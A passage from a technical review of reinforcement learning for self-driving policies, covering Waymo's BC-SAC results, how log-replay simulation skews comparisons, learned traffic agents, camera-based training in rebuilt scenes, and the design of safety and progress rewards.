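| BC-SAC | 3.72% | 2.59% | 3.61% |

The 38 per cent reduction in the paper's abstract compares BC-SAC with MGAIL after training on the hardest 10 per cent ((4.21 − 2.59) / 4.21 = 0.385). The reduction is 40 per cent against SAC and 55 per cent against BC. MGAIL is the fairer imitation baseline because it also trains in closed loop. Moving from BC to MGAIL removes 1.58 of the 3.20 percentage points between BC and BC-SAC, so about half of the improvement over behaviour cloning does not require a reward for safety.

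On the 1,200 test segments, MGAIL failed about 51 times and BC-SAC about 31. MGAIL's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points compared with 0.31 for BC-SAC. The true reduction in failures could easily be a quarter or a half. It is more certain that BC-SAC fails less often, because it had the lowest average failure rate on the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent of scenes whichever training set it used.

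SAC and BC-SAC share the same network and settings and differ only in BC-SAC's imitation updates. Adding those updates lowered the failure rate from 4.33 to 2.59 per cent. This is the cleanest of the four comparisons because the others change several things at once.

Choosing harder training scenes helped as much as changing the algorithm. MGAIL's failure rate fell by 42 per cent when it trained on the hardest 10 per cent of scenes instead of all of them. Difficulty may not explain the whole drop, because the hard training scenes came from the same collection as the hard test scenes, while the larger training set came from a different one. Training on only the hardest 1 per cent made BC worse again, probably because 40,000 segments are too few for a method that learns only by copying.

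### Ordinary scenes and lost progress

BC-SAC's advantage over MGAIL disappears on the full test set. These are the results after training on the hardest 10 per cent:

| Method | Failure rate, full test set | Route progress, full test set |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.81% | 87.6% |

Lu and colleagues include the 38 per cent in both the abstract and their summary on Waymo's website, but leave these figures out of both. The difference in failures between MGAIL and BC-SAC is small enough to be chance. When both methods train on all scenes, MGAIL's lead grows, with a failure rate of 2.48 per cent compared with 3.35 per cent for BC-SAC. BC-SAC had fewer failures than MGAIL on the full test set only when both trained on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes.

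Route progress is the distance the policy covers along its route, as a percentage of the distance the human covered. BC-SAC's was about 88%. A slower car has fewer chances to hit things, so some of the safety gain may come from caution. Caution can't account for all of it, though, because SAC was even slower and failed more often.

The reward is the most likely cause of the lost progress, so Lu and colleagues tested adding a bonus for moving forward, using a tenth of the hard training data. A small bonus raised progress considerably with little effect on safety, while a large one caused more failures. The trade-off between safety and progress can therefore be eased, but they did not report a full-size policy that combines normal progress with a 2.59 per cent failure rate.

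Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), an independent group, saw a similar effect in *V-Max*. They used SAC to train a policy on Waymo's public recordings, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The policy covered 79 per cent of the distance the human drivers had driven. When they added a bonus for progress and a penalty for leaving the route, it covered 165 per cent, and collisions did not increase.

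Charraut and colleagues also built their own version of BC-SAC. It completed 96.6 per cent of scenes without a failure, compared with 79.4 per cent for BC and 97.4 per cent for SAC alone. They did most of their tuning on SAC and kept the best of three runs for each method, so the small gap between SAC and BC-SAC means little, and BC could probably do better. Still, SAC did well without human examples, which suggests that imitation helped at Waymo partly by teaching the policy to make progress, which Waymo's reward left out. The imitation term did not make the ride smoother. SAC and BC-SAC each met the comfort limits in about 53 per cent of scenes, while the human drivers met them in 80 per cent.

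### Eighty failures

Lu and colleagues took 80 failures, 40 from BC-SAC and 40 from MGAIL, in the hardest 1 and 10 per cent of scenes and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| The car clips an object at its side | 8 | 16 |
| It drives into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| It leaves the road | 2 | 8 |
| It runs a red light and collides | 1 | 2 |
| It strays into another lane, or merges badly, and collides | 7 | 0 |
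| A replayed road user hits it after it departs from the recording | 15 | 6 |

These are shares of two equal samples, but BC-SAC fails less often, so multiplying the shares by the failure rates on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes gives a rough estimate of how often each fault occurs. BC-SAC would clip something in about 0.5 per cent of those scenes and MGAIL in about 1.7 per cent. BC-SAC would leave the road in about 0.1 per cent and MGAIL in about 0.8 per cent. The reward penalises both faults directly. In one published example, MGAIL hits a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC leaves enough room.

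BC-SAC did worse than MGAIL on lane errors, with seven to MGAIL's none. The reward contains no traffic rules, so driving in the wrong lane is penalized only when another vehicle comes within a metre. Because the discount factor is so low, the policy may not respond to that penalty until it is too late to return to the lane. Imitation should discourage such moves, but the policy may already be in a situation that the recordings do not cover.

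Collisions with replayed road users are BC-SAC's largest category of failure. If the policy slows down at an intersection that the human drove straight through, the recorded car behind keeps its speed and runs into it, whereas a real driver would usually brake. Charraut and colleagues describe this as a common problem with log replay, and one of Lu and colleagues' examples shows it happening to SAC.

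### How log replay affects the comparison

If none of these collisions would happen in real traffic, BC-SAC's failure rate on the hardest scenes would fall from 2.59 to about 1.6 per cent and MGAIL's from 4.21 to about 3.6. BC-SAC's rate would then be 55 per cent lower than MGAIL's instead of 38. This rough estimate comes from small samples and favours BC-SAC, since a car that brakes without reason can also cause a crash on a real road. But it suggests that log replay made BC-SAC look worse than it was.

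Other effects of log replay are harder to quantify. It favours imitation, because any driver who yielded to the human yields again at the same moment, which helps a policy that stays close to the recorded path. Log replay also affects what reinforcement learning teaches, since the reward penalises every close approach regardless of who caused it. BC-SAC may have learned to keep to the human's speed partly because the cars behind it could not brake. That helps in a test with the same simulator but may be of little use on the road. Lu and colleagues limited the problem by keeping segments to ten seconds and using the imitation term to hold the policy near the recordings.

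*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that measures that compare a planner with the recording penalise it for not imitating the human, even when the other cars react. Route progress in Waymo's experiment is such a measure, because a policy loses progress whenever it waits where the human went ahead, even if waiting was sensible.

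Log replay can severely distort results once a car leaves its recorded path. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenes for *ReactSim-Bench* in which the car takes a feasible path that differs from the recording and forces others to respond. With log replay, 83 per cent of these scenes ended in at least one collision with the car. They chose the scenes for such conflicts, so the figure does not measure how often log replay fails in ordinary tests.

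Earlier work at Waymo better shows the effect on a comparison between policies. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) tested three imitation policies in busy scenes, on routes that the human driver had not taken. They ran each policy once with log replay and once with up to eight nearby road users reacting to it.

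| Policy | Collisions, log replay | Collisions, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 32.3% | 17.2% |
| MGAIL | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| MGAIL with a BC term | 14.1% | 7.3% |

In the later experiment, reactive traffic removed 40 to 48 per cent of the collisions but did not change the ranking of the three policies. BC-SAC's lead over MGAIL on hard scenes might also survive reactive traffic. However, none of those three policies had learned from a reward, and new routes take a car further from the recording than the scenes in that experiment did. Lu and colleagues named reactive traffic, for both training and testing, as a promising next step.

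## Building a simulator the policy can learn from

Lu and colleagues trained in a simulator where other road users repeated their recorded movements and the policy received everyone's position directly. Anyone building a simulator has to decide how other road users behave and what the policy observes. The behaviour of other road users determines what the policy can learn about interaction, and a camera-based policy can see the results of its own driving only if the simulator renders camera images. More realism usually takes more computing time, which matters because reinforcement learning needs a great many rollouts.

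### Four kinds of traffic and their false lessons

Because other cars in log replay follow their recorded movements, the policy can learn to rely on gaps that open at set times. It can also learn never to drive more cautiously than the human did, because the car behind cannot brake in response.

Rule-based drivers do react. The best known rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

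$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, s* her desired gap, s₀ the smallest gap she accepts, T her following time, and a and b her usual acceleration and braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with v₀ = 15 m/s, a = 1 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. If the policy cuts in five metres ahead at the same speed, the desired gap is 17 metres and the formula gives an acceleration of −10.8 m/s². An ordinary car cannot brake that hard, so unless the engineers cap the braking, cutting in works better in the simulator than on the road. The simulated drivers also never make room out of courtesy, since the only other vehicle in the formula is the one ahead. The policy can learn that waiting is useless and that others always yield to a car that forces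 its way in.

A learned traffic agent is a network trained on recorded traffic to predict how each road user will move next. It can hesitate, creep forward or give way as people do, but it also has the usual faults of imitation. After a few seconds it may drift off the road or into another car for no reason, so the policy may learn to stay too far from everyone. Engineers can train the agents harder to avoid collisions, but if the agents avoid every collision, the policy learns to push in, much as it does with rule-based drivers.

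In self-play, every car runs a copy of the policy that is learning, as in Apple's GIGAFLOW. Self-play needs no recorded driving, and the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy does, but the copies can settle on conventions that no human shares. For example, they might all learn that the faster car goes first through a narrow gap. A car would then speed up to claim priority, and a human driver coming the other way would not know the rule.

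### Training the traffic itself

Learned traffic agents often go through the same two stages as driving policies. Peng and colleagues trained a network that moves up to 128 road users at once, picking one of 169 combinations of forward and sideways acceleration for each of them at every step. It first learned by imitation from 486,000 recorded scenes. Because the network moves all the road users, it then served as its own simulator for reinforcement learning, running on its own output for eight seconds per scene. The reward subtracted each road user's distance from its recorded position and a penalty for collisions.

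They scored the result on Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic. The software runs each scene 32 times and builds histograms of quantities such as speed, distance to other vehicles and distance to the road edge. It then uses those histograms to estimate the probability of what happened in the recording. If half of a car's simulated speeds fall into the same bin as the recorded speed, that moment scores 0.5 for speed. The benchmark combines these scores into an overall realism score.

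| Network | Realism | Collision score | Mean distance from recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, imitation only | 0.490 | 0.544 | 6.33 m |
| 1 million, reinforcement learning only | 0.320 | 0.239 | 7.79 m |
| 1 million, both stages | 0.597 | 0.863 | 2.44 m |
| 10 million, imitation only | 0.549 | 0.673 | 4.51 m |
| 10 million, both stages | 0.608 | 0.877 | 2.43 m |
| The recording itself | 0.722 | 1.000 | 0 m |

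The collision score also measures agreement with the recordings, so a score of 0.877 does not mean that 12 per cent of the cars crashed. The small network trained with both stages did better than one ten times its size trained by imitation alone. Most of this improvement did not depend on penalising collisions, since the small network's collision score still rose from 0.544 to 0.834 with the penalty set to zero. This suggests that the network had mainly lacked practice in closed loop. Fine-tuning also made the larger network's accelerations and turning speeds match human ones slightly less well.

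Newer agents start from a much higher level and gain less. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, used the realism score itself as the reward. The difficulty is that the benchmark gives one score to a whole group of rollouts, while reinforcement learning needs to know which rollouts were good. Their solution is to leave out each rollout in turn and score the rest. If the score without rollout i is RMM with the subscript −i, its reward is

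$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{RMM}_{-j}-\text{RMM}_{-i}$$

Suppose the team runs four rollouts and scores the realism of the remaining three with each one left out in turn. The score is 0.78 without the first, second or third rollout and 0.74 without the fourth, so the average is 0.77. Each rollout earns the average minus the score without it. The fourth earns 0.03, because the group looks less realistic without it, and the others earn −0.01 each.

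This raised realism from 0.7824 to 0.7867 on the benchmark's test scenes. The gain is tiny but probably real, since a similar gain on the validation scenes was several times the standard error. A supervised method that started from the same kind of network reached 0.7856. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports 0.7858 after following reinforcement learning with another round of imitation. Ahmadi and colleagues also tried a reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. Realism on the validation scenes fell from 0.7804 to 0.7786, so traffic that avoids collisions is not necessarily more humanlike. They acknowledge that scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate.

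In *RIFT*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned agents to create demanding encounters for a car under test. They took a planner trained by imitation on nuPlan recordings and moved it to CARLA, where it controls the vehicles most likely to meet that car. For each vehicle, the planner proposes a set of paths. The reward function scores all of them, and training raises the probability of those that score above the set's average. Training changes only the part of the network that ranks paths, so their shapes stay as humanlike as before.

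The agents' route progress rose from 564 to 995, but they did not become safer. Collisions per kilometre were 5.06 with imitation and 6.83 after fine-tuning, a difference well within the variation between runs. A version with PPO's usual limit on updates had only 2.03 collisions per kilometre, with progress of 655. The evidence for greater realism is weak because neither measure compares the agents with human drivers. One checks whether speeds and accelerations follow a bell curve, and the other measures the distance from a target speed in CARLA.

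Chen and colleagues tested the rule-based planner PDM-Lite among imitation agents and among fine-tuned ones. Its driving score was 78 with the imitation agents and 95 with the fine-tuned agents, largely because the imitation agents obstructed it in 23 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned agents never did. A policy trained among agents that stall in the road will receive low returns for failures it did not cause.

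### Positions or pictures

Privileged policies receive structured inputs, such as object positions and road lines, that leave out perception problems like glare or a cyclist the camera barely picks up.

Camera-based policies need images, and game engines such as CARLA's can draw them from any viewpoint, but the streets look artificial. Researchers therefore increasingly rebuild real streets from recordings. 3D Gaussian splatting represents a street as many soft blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. It adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recording car's positions match the recorded ones. To render a new view, it projects the blobs onto the image and blends them in order of depth. This is much faster than earlier neural methods, but the images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recording car's path.

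### RAD: reinforcement learning in rebuilt streets

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *RAD* that they were the first to train a camera-based policy by reinforcement learning in scenes rebuilt from recorded drives. They had 2,000 hours of recorded human driving. The network first learned to detect road lines and other road users, then to imitate the drivers. From the same recordings, the team chose 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic and rebuilt each as a separate scene, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. Every half second, the policy picks one of 61 sideways and one of 61 forward movements. All other road users move as they did in the recording, a method called log replay.

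The reward consists of four penalties:

- touching a moving road user
- touching a stationary obstacle
- straying more than two metres from the human's path
- pointing more than 40 degrees away from the human's heading

Each of these also ends the rollout, because the rendered images become unreliable afterwards. The penalty for collisions with moving road users trains the choice of forward movement, and the other three train the steering.

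In the last stage, Gao and colleagues alternated PPO updates on rollouts with imitation updates on human driving. They tested several ratios of the two on the 337 test scenes.

| Reinforcement learning updates per imitation update | Clips with a collision | Mean distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.238 m |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.274 m |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.257 m |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.323 m |
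| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 0.345 m |

The paper's main claim is that RAD collides a third as often as imitation methods. This compares RAD with VADv2, the best of three imitation baselines, which collided in 27.0 per cent of clips. The imitation-only version of RAD is a fairer comparison because it uses the same network, and the reduction is still large, from about 77 clips to 30. The evidence for choosing four updates is weaker, since the difference between 30 collisions and the 42 with eight updates could be due to chance, and the team appears to have picked the ratio on the scenes it used for the final result. The paper also reports no measure of progress, and RAD's reward does not penalise waiting, so some of the safety may come from driving slowly, as it may have at Waymo.

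PPO achieved this only with some additional training terms. Without them, the collision rate was 24.9 per cent, no better than imitation. After a collision with something ahead, these terms raise the probability of all slower movements, and after a collision from behind, that of all faster ones. The rule for collisions from behind is risky with log replay, because replayed cars don't react to the policy. If the policy slows down for a pedestrian and the replayed car behind hits the policy's car, training makes the policy more likely to speed up in that situation. Gao and colleagues name the lack of reactions as a limitation, along with poor rendering of pedestrians, low light and views that the recording did not cover.

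### PerlAD: skipping the pictures

*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids rendering by limiting each rollout to one decision. The network receives a recorded set of camera images, detects the road and the other vehicles, and chooses a path, which it has learned to do by imitation. Reinforcement learning trains the choice of speed. The policy samples 32 target speeds, and a simple simulator tests each one by moving boxes along lines for two seconds. A second network predicts how the other vehicles would respond to the car's planned movement. The policy then becomes more likely to choose the speeds whose reward exceeds the group's average.

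The traffic therefore reacts, but the policy never sees images that result from its own driving, so it cannot practise recovering from a series of small errors. On Bench2Drive it scored 78.7, compared with 71.4 for Raw2Drive, which learns by driving in the simulator. SimLingo, which uses imitation alone, scored higher than both, at 85.1. Gao and colleagues argue that recorded images avoid the gap between artificial and real pictures. Their experiments do not test this, because both the recordings and the benchmark come from CARLA.

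They also measured how training with reactive traffic affected collisions. On ten difficult routes, the policy had 0.20 collisions per 100 metres when it trained with recorded traffic movements and 0.09 when predicted reactions gradually replaced them. The benefit levelled off once about 30 per cent of the training samples used reactions. Ten routes is a small sample, but the result supports using reactive traffic in training as well as in tests.

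### AlpaGym: connecting simulator, policy and learner

Training in rendered scenes requires running three large programs together. NVIDIA's AlpaGym connects the simulator AlpaSim, the policy and the training system Cosmos-RL, which updates the policy's weights. AlpaGym requests rollouts for a set of scenes, collects the results, computes the rewards and passes them to Cosmos-RL, which uses GRPO by default. The new weights then go to the copies of the policy driving in the simulator.

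These parts run asynchronously, so new rollouts can start while the learner is still processing old ones. If a batch of rollouts takes 60 seconds and an update takes 20, a cycle takes 80 seconds when they run in turn and about 60 when they overlap. The drawback is that some rollouts come from a slightly older policy than the one they update. NVIDIA recommends monitoring this lag, along with the rollout rate, failure rates, and the mean and spread of the reward.

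In the example, a faster learner would not help, because the rollouts are the slowest part. Which part is slowest depends on the model and the simulator. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a study of robot training, found that no single way of dividing graphics processors between simulation and learning was best for every model and simulator. One of its models outputs a sequence of actions at once, so the simulator runs about 15 steps for each call to the model, and simulation speed matters more. Driving policies can similarly save time by deciding less often. A 20-second scene needs 40 calls to the policy at two decisions a second, compared with 200 at ten a second. Lim and colleagues collected 2,048 decisions per batch from their 48 simulator sessions, or roughly one scene from each.

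Memory and storage are further limits. The model that AlpaGym currently supports has 10 billion parameters and is too large to train on one graphics processor. Each rebuilt scene takes about 1.5 gigabytes, and the full public set takes about 1.5 terabytes. NVIDIA's guide gives no measured rollout rate, and the *AlpaGym* project page lists throughput as ongoing work.

### Checks before training

Replaying the human drive is the first step in diagnosing an imitation policy, and it also tests the simulator and its reward. If the human's path earns a penalty in log replay, usually a vehicle's box is too large, the map is wrong or the controller does not follow the path. In rebuilt scenes, engineers should also give the policy the recorded image and the rendered one from the same position and compare the plans it makes from each. They can then move the viewpoint sideways in small steps. If the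 plan suddenly changes at 1.5 metres and nothing in the scene explains it, rollouts should end before the car gets that far.

The next test is how other traffic responds when the car departs from the recording. *PerlAD* has a good design for this, with 160 scenes in which the car brakes suddenly and 40 in which it pulls out from a standstill. Within two seconds, its reactive vehicles collided with the car in 70 of the 200 scenes, compared with 147 and 166 for two alternatives. Some of the 70 collisions may be unavoidable. The test should also record how hard the other vehicles brake and how often they refuse to give way, and compare both with human driving, because traffic that stops for everything would get a perfect score if only collisions were counted.

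Comparing simulated with real outcomes is the hardest and most important check. Peng and colleagues came close to it by ranking 64 planners in traffic controlled by their agents. They had no way of knowing how the planners would do on real roads, so they compared this ranking with the one from log replay. Fine-tuning the larger network raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.845 to 0.866, but a simulator could score well on this measure by reproducing the errors of log replay.

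A company with test vehicles can check its simulator better by taking several versions of its driving software that have already been on the road and running them in simulations of the same places. It can then compare, in simulation and on the road, how often each version brakes hard, comes too close to someone or needs its safety driver to take over. If the versions rank differently in simulation than on the road, reinforcement learning in that simulator may well improve the wrong behaviour.

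## Writing a reward for safety and progress

Writing the reward requires deciding what counts as good driving and how much progress justifies a given risk.

### What the terms measure

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, group the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most terms come in several versions, each with weaknesses.

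| Term | Common measurements at each step | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A fixed penalty on contact, or one that grows with the car's speed v, such as −x(v² + 0.5) | A fixed penalty treats a parking bump like a high-speed crash |
| Near miss | Distance or time to a collision, if it falls below a limit | Depends on a forecast of what others will do |
| Leaving the road | Distance to the road edge, or any part of the car outside the drivable area | Depends on an accurate map |
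| Traffic rules | Speed above the limit, crossing on red, driving in the wrong lane | Drivers sometimes have to break a rule, for example to pass a stopped van |
| Progress | Speed, distance covered, or a bonus on arrival | Speed and distance also count in the wrong direction, unless measured along the route |
| Comfort | Acceleration, its rate of change (jerk), sharp steering | A penalty for hard braking discourages emergency stops |

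The choice of version matters because, with x = 1, the speed-dependent penalty for touching something rises from 4.5 at 2 metres per second to 100.5 at 10 metres per second.

To measure time to collision, the software predicts where all road users will be if they keep moving as they are now. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) predicts one second ahead in five steps and counts a violation if the car's outline overlaps another. At 10 metres per second, the penalty applies to a stationary van 8 metres ahead but not to one 12 metres ahead.

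Adding a reward term can lower a benchmark score even when the term reduces the behaviour it penalizes. In *DriveZero*, a term for red lights cut violations from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, counting only scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light, but all six nuPlan scores fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The nuPlan score does not account for red lights, so a team that chose reward terms by that score would have dropped this one.

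### Why safety and progress need each other

If a reward contains only penalties for collisions, near misses and leaving the road, the highest possible return is zero. A car can get that return by driving well or by parking in a quiet spot. An untrained policy often crashes when it moves, so stopping is an easy improvement for it to find.

Rewarding only progress has the opposite fault. If the car behind the double-parked van earns a point for every metre, waiting for a gap reduces its total. It earns as many points by taking a one-second gap as a six-second gap, as long as it gets through. If it crashes, it loses only the points it would have earned afterwards.

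An imitation objective allows a simpler reward, because the policy learns from recorded drivers to pull away, keep to its lane and brake smoothly. Waymo used two safety terms and RAD used four penalties, both relying on imitation for these behaviors.

Jaeger and colleagues used no imitation, so their reward had to teach the policy to keep to its lane. Without a penalty for distance from the lane centre, the policy learned to drive but used the whole road surface without regard to lanes. Imitation does not always fill such gaps in the reward completely. Waymo's policy was trained with imitation and still lost progress.

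### Adding or multiplying the terms

Most of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add their terms together, often with a weight for each. The alternative is to multiply progress by factors between 0 and 1 that shrink when the car drives badly.

Suppose a drive completes 0.8 of its route, with a factor of 0.5 for getting too close to other cars and 0.9 for a slightly rough ride. Multiplying the three numbers gives a reward of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. A weighted sum with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.76.

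| Drive | Route completion | Distance factor | Comfort factor | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes far but too close to others | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Faultless but less far | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Never moves | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The sum is the same for the dangerous drive and the faultless one, and the parked car's sum is more than half as large. Other weights would give the two moving cars different sums, but the parked car would still receive the full weight for safety and comfort.

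However, multiplying the terms does not give safety priority over progress. If driving too close multiplies the reward by 0.5, a policy that doubles its progress by doing so gets the same reward as if it had kept its distance. A factor of zero also cancels every other term in the reward. Because an untrained policy can't avoid a rough ride, Jaeger and colleagues keep the comfort factor above zero so that the policy can earn some reward from the start of training.

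*DriveZero* combines the two forms. Its reward is the sum of a penalty for collisions or leaving the road, a bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal point, and a product of six scores for lane-keeping, comfort, speeding and similar qualities. The product is divided by 110, the number of steps in a rollout, so perfect scores at every step add up to 1. None of the six scores measures progress, so only the goal bonus directly rewards the car for moving.

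### Rare signals, early endings and the discount factor

A sparse reward, such as a bonus for arriving, is zero at almost every step. At ten decisions a second and 16 km/h, a one-kilometre route takes more than 2,000 steps, and a single bonus at the end gives very little information about which decisions were good. A dense reward, such as one for each metre of progress, gives the policy something to learn from at almost every step. But the more closely a dense reward prescribes how to drive, the more the policy depends on the designer's idea of good driving.

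Many teams end the rollout when the car collides, which penalizes the policy by taking away the rewards it could still have earned. This works only if those rewards are positive. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 10, and a car stuck behind an obstacle loses 0.5 at each of the next 30 steps. The car loses 15 if it waits but only 10 if it crashes, because the crash ends the rollout. Abouelazm and colleagues cite an example of this kind from Knox and colleagues, in which penalties for lost time make a long wait score worse than a crash.

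The discount factor γ can make a distant crash almost disappear from the return. At 0.99 and at 0.92, a penalty of 100 that arrives 50 steps ahead counts as

$$100\times0.99^{50}\approx60.5\qquad\text{or}\qquad100\times0.92^{50}\approx1.5$$

At ten decisions a second, 50 steps take five seconds. If speeding up now earned two extra points but led to that crash, it would increase the policy's discounted return with γ = 0.92 but greatly reduce it with γ = 0.99.

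The discount factor γ sets a horizon in steps, so the horizon in seconds depends on the length of a step. At two decisions a second, the same 50 steps last 25 seconds, so a team that changes the decision rate should adjust γ as well. A factor very close to 1 slows learning, because the return then includes noise from many later events that have little to do with the current action. Discounting also makes the policy prefer early progress to late progress. Jaeger and colleagues rely on this effect instead of adding a separate reward for speed.

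### CaRL: paying for the route

Jaeger and colleagues trained a privileged policy with PPO and no imitation stage. It sees a top-down picture of the road and other road users, and its network has only 2 million parameters. The reward at step t is

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T$$

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole route is worth at most 100 points. The factors p are soft penalties:

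- 0 on the pavement or in an oncoming lane
- from 1 at the lane centre down to 0 on the lane marking, outside intersections
- from 1 at the speed limit down to 0 at 8 km/h above it
- 0.5 after a time-to-collision violation
- between 1 and 0.5 for comfort, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds

In CARLA, a single comfort or time-to-collision violation reduces the reward for 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

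Six events end the rollout: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and barely moving for 90 seconds. The extra penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest.

Most of what a policy loses in a crash is the future reward it can no longer earn; the penalty T takes only 1 point more. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, a car on a one-kilometre training route worth 100 points earns at most 0.046 points per step. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of such steps is worth 0.046 / (1 − 0.99), or about 4.6 points. A policy that crashes well before the end of the route therefore loses about 5.6 points in total. Raising T much further could discourage an untrained policy from moving at all.

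The car receives no reward while it is in the oncoming lane, so if it drives 20 metres there to pass the double-parked van, it loses 2 of the 100 points on a one-kilometre route. If it never passes, the rollout ends after 90 seconds and it loses the points for the rest of the route. Passing is therefore better as long as the risk of a crash is small.

Many earlier systems used a more detailed, shaped reward. Roach, a reinforcement learning planner for CARLA, earns points for matching a speed, position and heading computed by hand-written rules. One flaw in this reward is that a car stopped at a red light earns the maximum reward for speed. Some policies learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red again.

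Jaeger and colleagues trained with both rewards and two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the set of simulator steps used for one update of the network. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of driving scores on longest6 v2 across five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the Roach reward and large batches, the policy stood still on many routes and collected reward for its position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger batches average out the random variation that would otherwise move the policy away from this behavior. The policy may instead have been learning slowly, because with a fixed number of simulator steps, a batch four times as large allows only a quarter as many updates. Consistent with this, the policy had begun to accelerate,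 but not to steer, by the end of training.

At this scale, the best result is 38 with CaRL's simple reward and 34 with Roach's reward, a gap that could be due to chance. The simple reward's advantage is that it works with large batches, which let many simulators collect data in parallel.

The team then increased training from 10 million to 300 million simulator steps and raised the mini-batch size to 16,384. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. Training took a week on one server with eight GPUs.

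| Planner on longest6 v2 | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator | 7 | 39% |

CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because CaRL also had 30 times the data, a wider view and other improvements. PlanT came within two points of CaRL by imitating a rule-based driver on about 470,000 recorded frames, though that driver had the unrealistic advantage of knowing which dangerous situation was coming. CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that ran red lights.

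CaRL trained its nuPlan policy on 500 million steps. A nuPlan test always lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finishes its route before then gets no further reward. This led the policy to drive aggressively, so CaRL added a reward for every step without a crash.

| Planner on nuPlan | Method | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
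| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, partly additive reward | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 |

CaRL's lead over imitation is much larger in reactive traffic, probably partly because half of its training scenes used the same rule-based traffic as the test.

The last row complicates the case for multiplication, because its reward added time to collision, speed and comfort to progress, with the same weights as the nuPlan score, and the policy still beat the rule-based planner in both kinds of traffic. The team also doubled the training data for this version. In preliminary CARLA runs, the same kind of reward made driving worse because the policy tended to stand still. Whether an additive reward works depends partly on how the scenes begin. Cars in nuPlan start at the human driver's speed, and one that stops may be hit by replayed traffic, so the policy is less likely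 to learn to stand still.

### Taking safety out of the sum

Every reward described so far lets enough progress outweigh some risk. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye explain that a huge crash penalty is a poor solution because it makes the variance of the return very large. Suppose ordinary drives have returns between −1 and 1, and a crash with penalty r happens with probability p. Crashes contribute −pr to the average return, so r must be well above 1/p for them to dominate it. The variance then grows like pr², which is also well above 1/p.

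If one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, the penalty must exceed 10,000. A batch of 1,000 drives has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a crash, so most updates contain no information about crashes and an occasional one includes an enormous penalty. Three alternatives avoid choosing such a penalty directly.

**Constraints with Lagrange multipliers.** The designer sets a limit d on an expected cost, such as the share of drives with a collision, and training maximises the return within that limit. If J with subscript R is the expected return and J with subscript C the expected cost, the algorithm maximises

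$$J_R(\pi)-\mu\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

and adjusts the multiplier μ as it goes:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 drives and the policy has three per 1,000. With a step size η of 1,000, μ rises by 2 and the penalty for each collision increases. Once the collision rate is below the limit, μ falls again.

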